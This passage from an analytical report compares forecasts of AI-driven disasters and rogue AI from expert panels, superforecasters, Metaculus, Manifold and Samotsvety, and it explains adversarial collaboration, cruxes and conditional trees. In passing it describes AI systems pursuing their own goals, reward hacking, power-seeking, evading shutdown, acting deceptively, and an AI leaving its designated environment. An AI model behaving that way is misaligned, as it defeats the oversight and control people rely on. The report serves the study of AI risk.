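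The experts' even chance by 2035 means a 31 per cent probability overall. To get from 16 to 31 per cent in four years, the hazard they expect would have to rise to about 5 per cent a year, then fall back to about 4 per cent to reach 62 per cent by 2050. These differences are small, though, and the experts may just have picked round numbers for the dates.

The 16 per cent figure is only a guide. If "by 2031" means before that year begins, adding the risk during 2031 raises the figure to about 19 per cent by the end of the year. The calculation also assumes that the experts' answers about timing refer to an event before 2050. If they meant an event at any date, its first number should be higher than 62 per cent.

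A product of medians can mislead here, as with the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises. Suppose three people put the chance of an event by 2050 at 90, 62 and 40 per cent, and their answers about timing are 10, 25 and 60 per cent. The product of the medians is 16 per cent however the answers are paired. But if the person who said 90 per cent gave 10 for timing, and the one who said 62 gave 60, the three people's own probabilities for 2031 are 9, 37 and 10 per cent, with a median of 10. Other pairings give a median as high as 22.5 per cent. The institute could avoid this by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

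A bigger problem for anyone interested in rogue AI is that the panel's forecast also covers accidents and deliberate misuse. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A power cut that kills 50 people because an AI misread a sensor would count, and so would a criminal's use of AI to attack a hospital.

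An AI acting against its developer could cause some of these events, most obviously the cyberattacks, but the survey didn't record how often forecasters had that in mind. Estimating the chance of rogue AI therefore means assuming what share of the risk comes from systems doing things their developers and users would have stopped. If the share were a tenth, the chance of a rogue AI event on this scale by 2031 would be about 1.6 per cent. If it were a third, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Both shares are invented, and the panel's answers are little help in choosing between them.

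The damage threshold is also very high. The same survey asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A single event would have to do more damage than the experts expect from a year of reported American cybercrime. These figures leave out other countries, unreported losses and most physical damage, but they suggest that an AI-driven event is more likely to count because of deaths than financial damage.

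Forecasters also think governments may intervene. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

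### Why Metaculus is so much higher

The Metaculus question on AI malfunctions before 2032 has a similar death threshold but a damage threshold of only $1 billion. Its forecast is 80 per cent, about five times the panel's 16 per cent.

Much of the difference could come from the dollar thresholds. One billion dollars is about a twentieth of the losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, while $100 billion is nearly five times that total. The stricter Metaculus question puts a rough limit on how much this explains. It requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and anything that reaches either threshold also reaches the panel's. Anyone who answered both questions consistently would therefore give the panel's event at least as high a probability as the larger malfunction.

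In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus users gave the larger malfunction a 40 per cent chance, so they should have given the panel's event at least 40 per cent. The difference in thresholds can therefore account for at most 40 of the 64 points between their 80 per cent and the panel's 16 per cent, and at least 24 points must come from something else.

The forecasts from the previous winter, 75 and 25 per cent, leave less of the gap unexplained, since the thresholds could have accounted for up to 50 of 59 points. Around that time, Metaculus also showed means of 64.1 per cent for the easier question and 30.5 per cent for the harder one. Using means, the thresholds account for at most 34 of 48 points. They probably explain most of the gap, but not all of it in any of these comparisons.

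The rules on causes make the remaining gap more puzzling. Metaculus excludes disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from negligence, while the panel's "AI-driven event" seems to include both. The Metaculus probability should therefore be lower, but it is higher. Unless the Metaculus forecasters paid little attention to the exclusions, the two groups must disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be. The size of that disagreement is very uncertain because so few people answered the harder question.

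Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, give figures close to those on Metaculus. In October 2025, they put the chance of a $1 billion AI incident at 25 per cent by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. These figures imply that, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, the chance of a first incident averages about 21 per cent a year if none has happened yet. If that rate continued through 2031, the probability by the end of that year would be 77 per cent. The Manifold question doesn't isolate rogue behaviour either, because an ordinary mistake by an advanced AI can count.

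### AI that pursues its own goals

A survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland comes closer to the question of rogue AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The experts included safety researchers, company risk managers and policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

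The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. They rated only the risks they knew about, except when naming their main worries. For AI pursuing its own goals, 125 of them, or 46 per cent, claimed relevant expertise.

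For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no further safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming they would add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The average probability of catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals was about 17 per cent without further safeguards and 9 per cent with them.

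Saeri and colleagues' estimate is surprisingly high compared with the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's experts gave about 16 per cent to an AI-driven event that could have any cause and involve only 50 deaths. Saeri and colleagues report about the same probability for a much worse event with a single cause.

Part of the explanation is that "catastrophic" covers several kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists over a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, but also a total surveillance state, irreversible authoritarian rule and a global breakdown of trust. The experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Someone who expected AI to destroy privacy around the world without killing anybody would therefore have put points in the same category as someone who expected extinction.

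The definition of the risk is also broader than disobedience, because it covers systems that act against ethical standards as well as those that act against the goals of their designers or users. It might therefore include an AI that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders. However, the definition lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as causes, and power-seeking and self-copying as possible results, so most experts were probably thinking about something close to rogue AI.

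Another difference is that the 17 per cent is a mean, while the panel reports medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot. If 80 experts out of 100 said 5 per cent and the other 20 said 65, the mean would be 17 per cent and the median only 5. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, and that misalignment was one of the risks on which they differed more.

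The experts' comments differed widely. One expected that by 2030 AI models would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which could allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values that training had put into a model. These two experts could expect the same behavior from an AI and still give different answers, because the name of the risk refers to the AI's own goals.

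The format may have raised the numbers too. Even with safeguards, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, received at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in the catastrophe box just to avoid ruling it out. If 5 per cent is roughly the minimum this method produces, the 9 per cent for misalignment is less alarming than it looks.

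Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, and cite the stricter Metaculus question. This is a weak check, because 1.7 per cent and 17 per cent would also agree by that standard.

### A million deaths

In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates of the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year during the following decade. The group gave war a 23 per cent chance, natural pandemics 22 per cent and AI about 10 per cent.

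Six people answered the question about AI, and their probabilities were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. Samotsvety combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds. If each forecaster's odds are o = p/(1 − p), the group's odds are

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₆)^(1/6),

and its probability is O/(1 + O), or 9.7 per cent. The ordinary mean of the same answers is 17 per cent and the median is 13. The geometric method gives more weight to the people who said 1 and 2 per cent, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 per cent as about as large as the step from 25 to 40.

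The forecaster who answered 40 per cent explained how. They gave superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and a million deaths a 70 per cent chance if it did and 20 per cent if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40 per cent.

The 70 per cent figure covered AI takeovers, wars fought with AI and people misusing AI, while the 20 per cent figure covered only war and misuse. At least 12 of the 40 percentage points therefore have nothing to do with rogue AI, and the forecaster didn't say in the comment how many of the other 28 come from AI takeovers. Another forecaster said they wavered between 0.2 and 20 per cent.

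Samotsvety's forecast of 10 per cent over ten years comes to about 7 per cent by the end of 2031 if the risk is the same each year. In February 2026, the Manifold market on a rogue AI that kills a million people stood at about 6 per cent for the same date. Samotsvety's question also covers war and misuse, so one would expect a larger gap between the two figures. But the market had eight traders and Samotsvety had six forecasters, so a single person could have moved either figure by several points.

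### A tenth of humanity

Forecasters are far less worried about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

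If progress is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate is more than 12 times as high.

These are conditional forecasts, so a single figure for 2030 also requires a view on how fast AI will improve. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, and for simplicity treated everything else as slow, would get

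0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.26 per cent.

At 50 per cent, the result would be 0.54 per cent. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI early would therefore get an answer closer to 1 per cent, but not above it, unless they also thought such AI more dangerous than the median expert does.

Panellists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt. Some still thought a disaster on this scale was unlikely, because smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about warning shots.

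The institute also compared AI with other dangers. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30 per cent if progress was slow. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in everything that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, an "AI-related" catastrophe would include a pandemic that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help, so even these numbers cover more than rogue AI.

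Older estimates come from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. Using the same definition of an AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.01 per cent that one would occur by 2030, and 30 AI experts gave 0.35 per cent. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030, defined as a human population below 5,000, at one in a million, and the experts put it at one in 5,000.

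The experts' 0.35 per cent lies between the two figures from 2026. The newer panel's overall estimate would match it if the panel gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 29 per cent. Even then, experts' views may have changed. The panels had different members, and the later one had so much less time left before 2030 that the same probability would require nearly twice the yearly risk.

### What prominent people say

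News stories more often quote individuals. Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several of these in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly about the danger:

- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10 to 20 per cent.
- Dario Amodei said 10 to 25 per cent, for a catastrophic outcome.
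- Elon Musk said around 20 per cent.
- Roman Yampolskiy said 99.99 per cent.
- Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no figure but considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These people may not be estimating the same thing. Axios points out that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society. Some also count people using AI as a weapon. Several of the estimates are older than the article.

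These estimates also have no deadline. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's midpoint of 15 per cent would imply about a 1 per cent chance by the end of 2031 if he meant by the end of the century, and about 8 per cent if he meant within ten years.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He seems to be right that these estimates are imprecise, but a guess can still show whether someone considers a danger negligible. Longer discussion doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which covers a project between concerned and sceptical forecasters, reports a gap of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

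### The estimates in order

The table lists events roughly from the mildest to the most extreme. The fourth column converts each estimate to one for the end of 2031, assuming a constant hazard between the dates forecasters gave, or after the last one. It treats "by 2030" and "by 2031" as meaning by the end of those years. The results are approximate, especially for the rarest events.

| Event | Who and when | Original estimate | By end of 2031 | Isolates rogue behaviour? |
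|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused incident costing $1 billion, with deaths at $10 million each | Manifold, October 2025 | 71% by end of 2030 | 77% | No; mistakes count |
| AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Metaculus, 141 forecasters, autumn 2025 | 80% before 2032 | 80% | Partly; excludes human orders but includes errors |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, May–June 2026 | 62% by 2050 | 16% | No |
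| The same | Superforecasters in the same survey | 70% by 2050 | 18% | No |
| AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Metaculus, 41 forecasters, autumn 2025 | 40% before 2032 | 40% | Partly, as above |
| Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals | Saeri and colleagues, experts, September–November 2025 | 17% by 2030, or 9% with safeguards | 21%, or 11% with safeguards | Mostly; also covers unethical behaviour |
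| A million deaths in one year from AI | Samotsvety, six forecasters, October 2024 | 10% within ten years | 7% | No; war and misuse may count |
| A million deaths from a rogue AI | Manifold, eight traders, February 2026 | 3% before 2030, 10% before 2035 | 6% | Mostly; the act must be unexpected |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, May–June 2026 | By 2030: 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid | 0.13% or 1.2% | No |
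| The same | 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts | By 2030: 0.01% and 0.35% | 0.05% and 0.6% | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Hinton, Amodei and Musk, reported September 2026 | 10–25%, no deadline | Unknown | No |
| Human extinction from AI | 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts | By 2030: 0.0001% and 0.02% | 0.002% and 0.07% | No |

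## Why do forecasters disagree, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Wording explains some of these gaps, but people also give very different answers to the same question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this method adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both sides try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

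### Two months of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Because the organisers picked people who would disagree, the gap between the groups can't show how common either view is.

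All 22 estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counts only if humanity goes extinct or if, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI that seized permanent control but kept a large and productive population alive would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's forecast.

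By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers had responded to AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely than before. The sceptics' arguments therefore explain only part of this small change.

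Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary did notice one gap. When the sceptics described the concerned view, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's list of its own best arguments, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

Such projects also fairly often leave people's beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

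### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence after years of progress would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that, averaged over both answers, the crux would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

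Part of the reason is the limit from Bayes' theorem that also applied to question 16014. The more likely a yes is, the less it can raise the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who now puts that probability at 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of learning something that raises it to 1 per cent, which would still be 19 percentage points below the concerned group's median.

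An answer in 2030 may also reveal little about the rest of the century, because the deadline is 70 years later. The two sides may picture different events when they read a question. If a question asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster might imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically meets the criteria. Much of the dispute over what to call the break-in at Hugging Face is similar. The project may also have missed better questions, and nobody asked participants how they would react if several cruxes came true together.

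The groups also differed on which questions would most change their forecasts. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers can align AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Questions about the economy and many AI capabilities were poor cruxes for both, so faster progress on benchmarks might change few minds about catastrophe. METR (2025), which ran a pilot study with the institute on automated AI research, also reports significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's ability to do such research imply.

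In each group, one highly informative crux was whether the forecasters' own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something, but it could also mean that forecasters follow their peers.

### Has any crux come true?

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have declared the METR crux settled. After the UK institute's replication tests and the July attack, parts of it look much closer to being met than they did in 2023, but nobody has shown one system doing everything on the list in realistic conditions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought one of the project's written criteria was much harder than the others, because meeting it with a leading model on specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers.

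A better candidate is the question about a developer shutting down a power-seeking system, from a related study by the institute. OpenAI's response to the attack arguably meets the question's criteria.

The participants are anonymous, and none appears to have announced a change of mind since the summer. Some older evidence comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed some of the same superforecasters in July 2023 and again in early 2024. Of the seven who answered the second time, five had not changed their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, one had raised it from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. These two may have reacted to the news or to the exercise itself, which made them think through a series of bad scenarios.

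### What the two sides expect to happen

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the premises of such arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. These categories are also useful for understanding the institute's project, whose participants shared a written definition of catastrophe. They also agreed on an important prediction, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent.

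They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, that an advanced AI could kill everyone, and that society would respond badly. The difficulty of killing the last survivors on remote islands explains only some of the difference. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median forecast was still 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent in the other.

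Forecasters also disagree greatly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. But the groups gave similar chances that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years: 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that scale. A forecast with an early deadline therefore reflects both whether a forecaster thinks AI is dangerous and how soon they expect the danger.

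The two groups disagree because they reason differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much to infer from this last difference. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. Another accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter said that if such an argument fails to persuade people selected for their good predictions, that is strong evidence against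 it. This seems a fair criticism of the concerned group's confidence, but it is a weaker defence of the 0.12 per cent estimate, because a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish a 0.1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance on this one.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues tackled the problem by looking for better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. Assuming the event had happened, the interviewee gave a new estimate and named a further event by a later date. The result is a conditional tree, with events as branching points and a revised probability at the end of each path.

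The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one that passed a first selection.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information, which measures how far the answer should move a forecaster on average. If U is the disaster they are predicting, c is a yes to the question and ¬c is a no, then

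VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|¬c), P(U)).

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give numbers that show how this works. A concerned forecaster puts the catastrophe at 25 per cent and gives a crux, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2 per cent. If it doesn't, it rises to 29.7 per cent. The two distances are about 0.123 and 0.0057, so

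VOI = 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029.

The most valuable possible answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For somebody who puts the chance at 25 per cent, that answer is worth 0.25 × ln(1/0.25) + 0.75 × ln(1/0.75), or about 0.562. The crux is therefore worth about 5 per cent of the maximum. Using this percentage lets us compare people who start from very different estimates.

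The table shows the superforecasters' average answers for some of the questions. The last row is a popular question from a forecasting platform.

| Event | By | Chance of a yes | A yes multiplies extinction risk by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which no human intended, and the global response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
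| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading AI behaved deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.0% |
| An AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |

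On average, the questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The platforms' AI questions were also more often about the speed of progress (about 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the questions from the interviews) and less often about harm done by AI (7 per cent, compared with 20).

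The "nine times" figure calls for considerable caution, because it rests on eight people, all sceptical about extinction, and no individual question differed significantly from any other. Leaving out one forecaster's answer to one question would also reduce the ratio from nine to roughly six. That forecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5 per cent chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent. This made the question worth 25 per cent of the maximum to them, while the published averages imply that it was worth only about 0.5 per cent to the other seven.

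The comparison also favours the interview questions, because the researchers selected most of them for doing well in a first round, whereas the platform questions were the most popular ones. People write platform questions for many reasons, but rarely to predict extinction. The answers also measure only how much forecasters think they would change their minds. It will become clearer whether they actually do from 2030, when the first questions resolve.

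The superforecasters also considered combinations of the first four events in the table. If all four happened, including the deaths of a million people, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be about 10.7 times as high, rising from 0.94 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. That is still lower than the concerned experts' average in 2023, which was about 17 per cent before any of these events had happened.

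### The record on AI so far

Some of the AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, and both groups did badly on the best-known ones. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the benchmark results that occurred. This account of the follow-up is second-hand, but the Olympiad forecasts are consistent with it.

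The experts came closer, though this isn't strong evidence that they are right about extinction. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so several missed forecasts may come from a single mistake about the pace of AI. An early check also tends to catch forecasts of slow progress before forecasts of fast progress. If an event happens in 2025, a forecast of 2035 is already wrong, but a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2032 can't be shown to be too early until 2032 is over.

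Forecasts about behaviour and harm have a more mixed record. An AI left its designated environment more than two years earlier than Metaculus users expected. But Ånestrand expected 100,000 self-supporting AI copies by November 2026, and there is no sign of them. Forecasters were right to give low odds to an AI cyberattack causing a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025. A forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that little harm will follow soon, because harm also depends on what people allow AI to do and how they respond.

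### From two years to eighty

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved quickly. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most evidence about this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years. Experts beat simple extrapolation on some slow-moving political questions over 25 years, but they were much less accurate over that period than over two years.

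There are good reasons to think that superforecasters are less skilled at questions about rogue AI. Forecasters who answer many short-term questions find out within months whether they were too confident, and can correct for it. Elections and wars also have long histories that give a starting estimate, while rogue superintelligence has none. Superforecasters' general knowledge is still of some use, since a struggle with an AI would involve governments, armies and supply chains, which AI researchers may know little about. But nobody has tested how well this knowledge carries over to forecasting such a struggle.

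The forecasts for 2031 are five years out, which puts them somewhere between these cases. They deserve more trust than those for 2100, particularly for events like break-ins, which have now happened several times, so forecasters have past cases to count.

For the most extreme events, even the outcome would barely show who was right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the sceptics will have given that result 99.88 per cent and the concerned group 80 per cent. The evidence then favours the sceptics by only

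0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25 to 1.

A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's forecast by 0.20 / 0.0012, or about 167 to 1, but people might not survive to use that evidence.

### Rewards that nobody can collect

A market on extinction has the same problem. Suppose a share pays out if AI kills everyone before 2100. A trader who buys it loses the money if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't, so the share is worthless even to a buyer who is certain that extinction is coming. A trader who cares only about winnings should sell at any price above zero, so we could learn nothing about the risk from a low price. Markets on smaller disasters have a milder version of the problem, because traders might care little about their play money after a million deaths.

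Distant deadlines distort prices in the other direction. If a market for 2050 stands at 10 per cent, a trader who thinks the true chance is 1 per cent can buy a "no" share for 0.90 with an expected value of 0.99. The expected profit is 10 per cent over more than 20 years, or about 0.4 per cent a year. Most traders would rather use their money elsewhere, so the price may stay uncorrected.

Because the outcome was not yet known, the organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants predict the median forecast of another group and earn more the closer they get, so the organisers can pay them immediately. The organisers hoped that capable people who study a question carefully would reach similar conclusions, which would make working out the truth the best way to predict what the others say.

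But the method rewards agreement with the other group, whether or not that group is right. A participant who has a strong reason to believe 20 per cent, but expects everyone else to miss it and say 1 per cent, earns the most by predicting 1 per cent. If everyone else makes the same mistake, such as underestimating the pace of AI, a participant gets the best score by making it too.

People who do well under reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, which supports the method. In the tournament, the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median chance of 0.088 per cent to AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. This top fifth may understand the risk better, or may just be better at guessing what their peers think.

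### Small markets and who joins them

Real-money and play-money markets work best when many people with different information trade. Several of the Manifold markets on rogue AI had between three and nine traders. In a common design, software holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. If the pool starts with 100 of each, the price is 50 per cent, and a single bet of 50 units on "yes" moves it to about 69 per cent. If nobody with a different opinion notices, the price stays there and looks the same as one set by hundreds of traders.

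Traders also choose their own questions. Someone who worries about rogue AI is more likely to look for a market on it than someone who finds the idea silly, and play money gives the sceptic little reason to bet against it. Selection affects panels too. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore be higher than that of AI researchers in general, though this doesn't make the experts wrong.

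### Is a rough number better than none?

Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both of the institute's studies, defends these forecasts as a starting point. He says experts and good forecasters might all be wrong, but without a reference set of probabilities people find it much harder to say where they disagree. Two people who put the risk at 0.12 and 20 per cent could both say that "AI could be dangerous". Once they have given their numbers, they can at least ask each other what would change those estimates.

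An imprecise number can also still affect a decision. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity will die, because both are "too damn high". In the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the danger from AI, but both groups would have given it the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

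Stating a guess as a number can make it look like a measurement. When members of the public were asked about the risk of human extinction, their median answer fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million after researchers changed the format of the question and the examples beside it. The respondents evidently had no stable probability in mind. Experts have thought about the subject far more, but the tournament's background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent. Participants may have stayed close to those figures.

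One remedy is to report how much evidence supports a forecast. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur, and separately how strong it is that the harm will not. It calls the resulting measures belief and plausibility. In the usual version of this method, belief is the weight of evidence for the event, and plausibility is 100 per cent minus the weight of evidence against it. To take invented figures, if one forecaster judges that 5 per cent of the weight supports a rogue AI disaster and 60 per cent counts against it, belief is 5 per cent and plausibility is 40 per cent. Another forecaster might arrive at 9 and 11 per cent. Both could reasonably give 10 per cent as their single best guess, but new evidence should change the first forecaster's guess much more than the second's.

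## How could the question be written so that it can be settled?

Part of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from the wording of the question, and a careful writer can remove some of it. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, says that writers can either leave a concept loose and accept that forecasters will have slightly different events in mind, or spend a lot of effort making it precise. Sempere doesn't think either option is great.

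Precise rules can also produce answers that seem wrong. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects bets that people lost on technicalities. Traders on Polymarket bet over $100 million in cryptocurrency on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in jackets that might or might not count. Most news organisations avoided the word "suit" at first but later began to use it, and the people deciding the answer switched sides several times before settling on no. Alexander thinks rules are never detailed enough, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen.

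The Forecasting Research Institute wanted its definition of "existential catastrophe" to include an unrecoverable dystopia, in which people survive but permanently lose any prospect of a good future. It dropped the idea after several interviews with experts failed to produce satisfactory criteria. Its more worried advisers thought that extinction and irreversible collapse would cover enough of the risk. This made the question easier to settle, but excluded an AI that ruled over a large and productive population. One reader suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That is closer to what people fear, but the resolver would have to judge what an AI could do as well as what it had done.

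### Acts or aims

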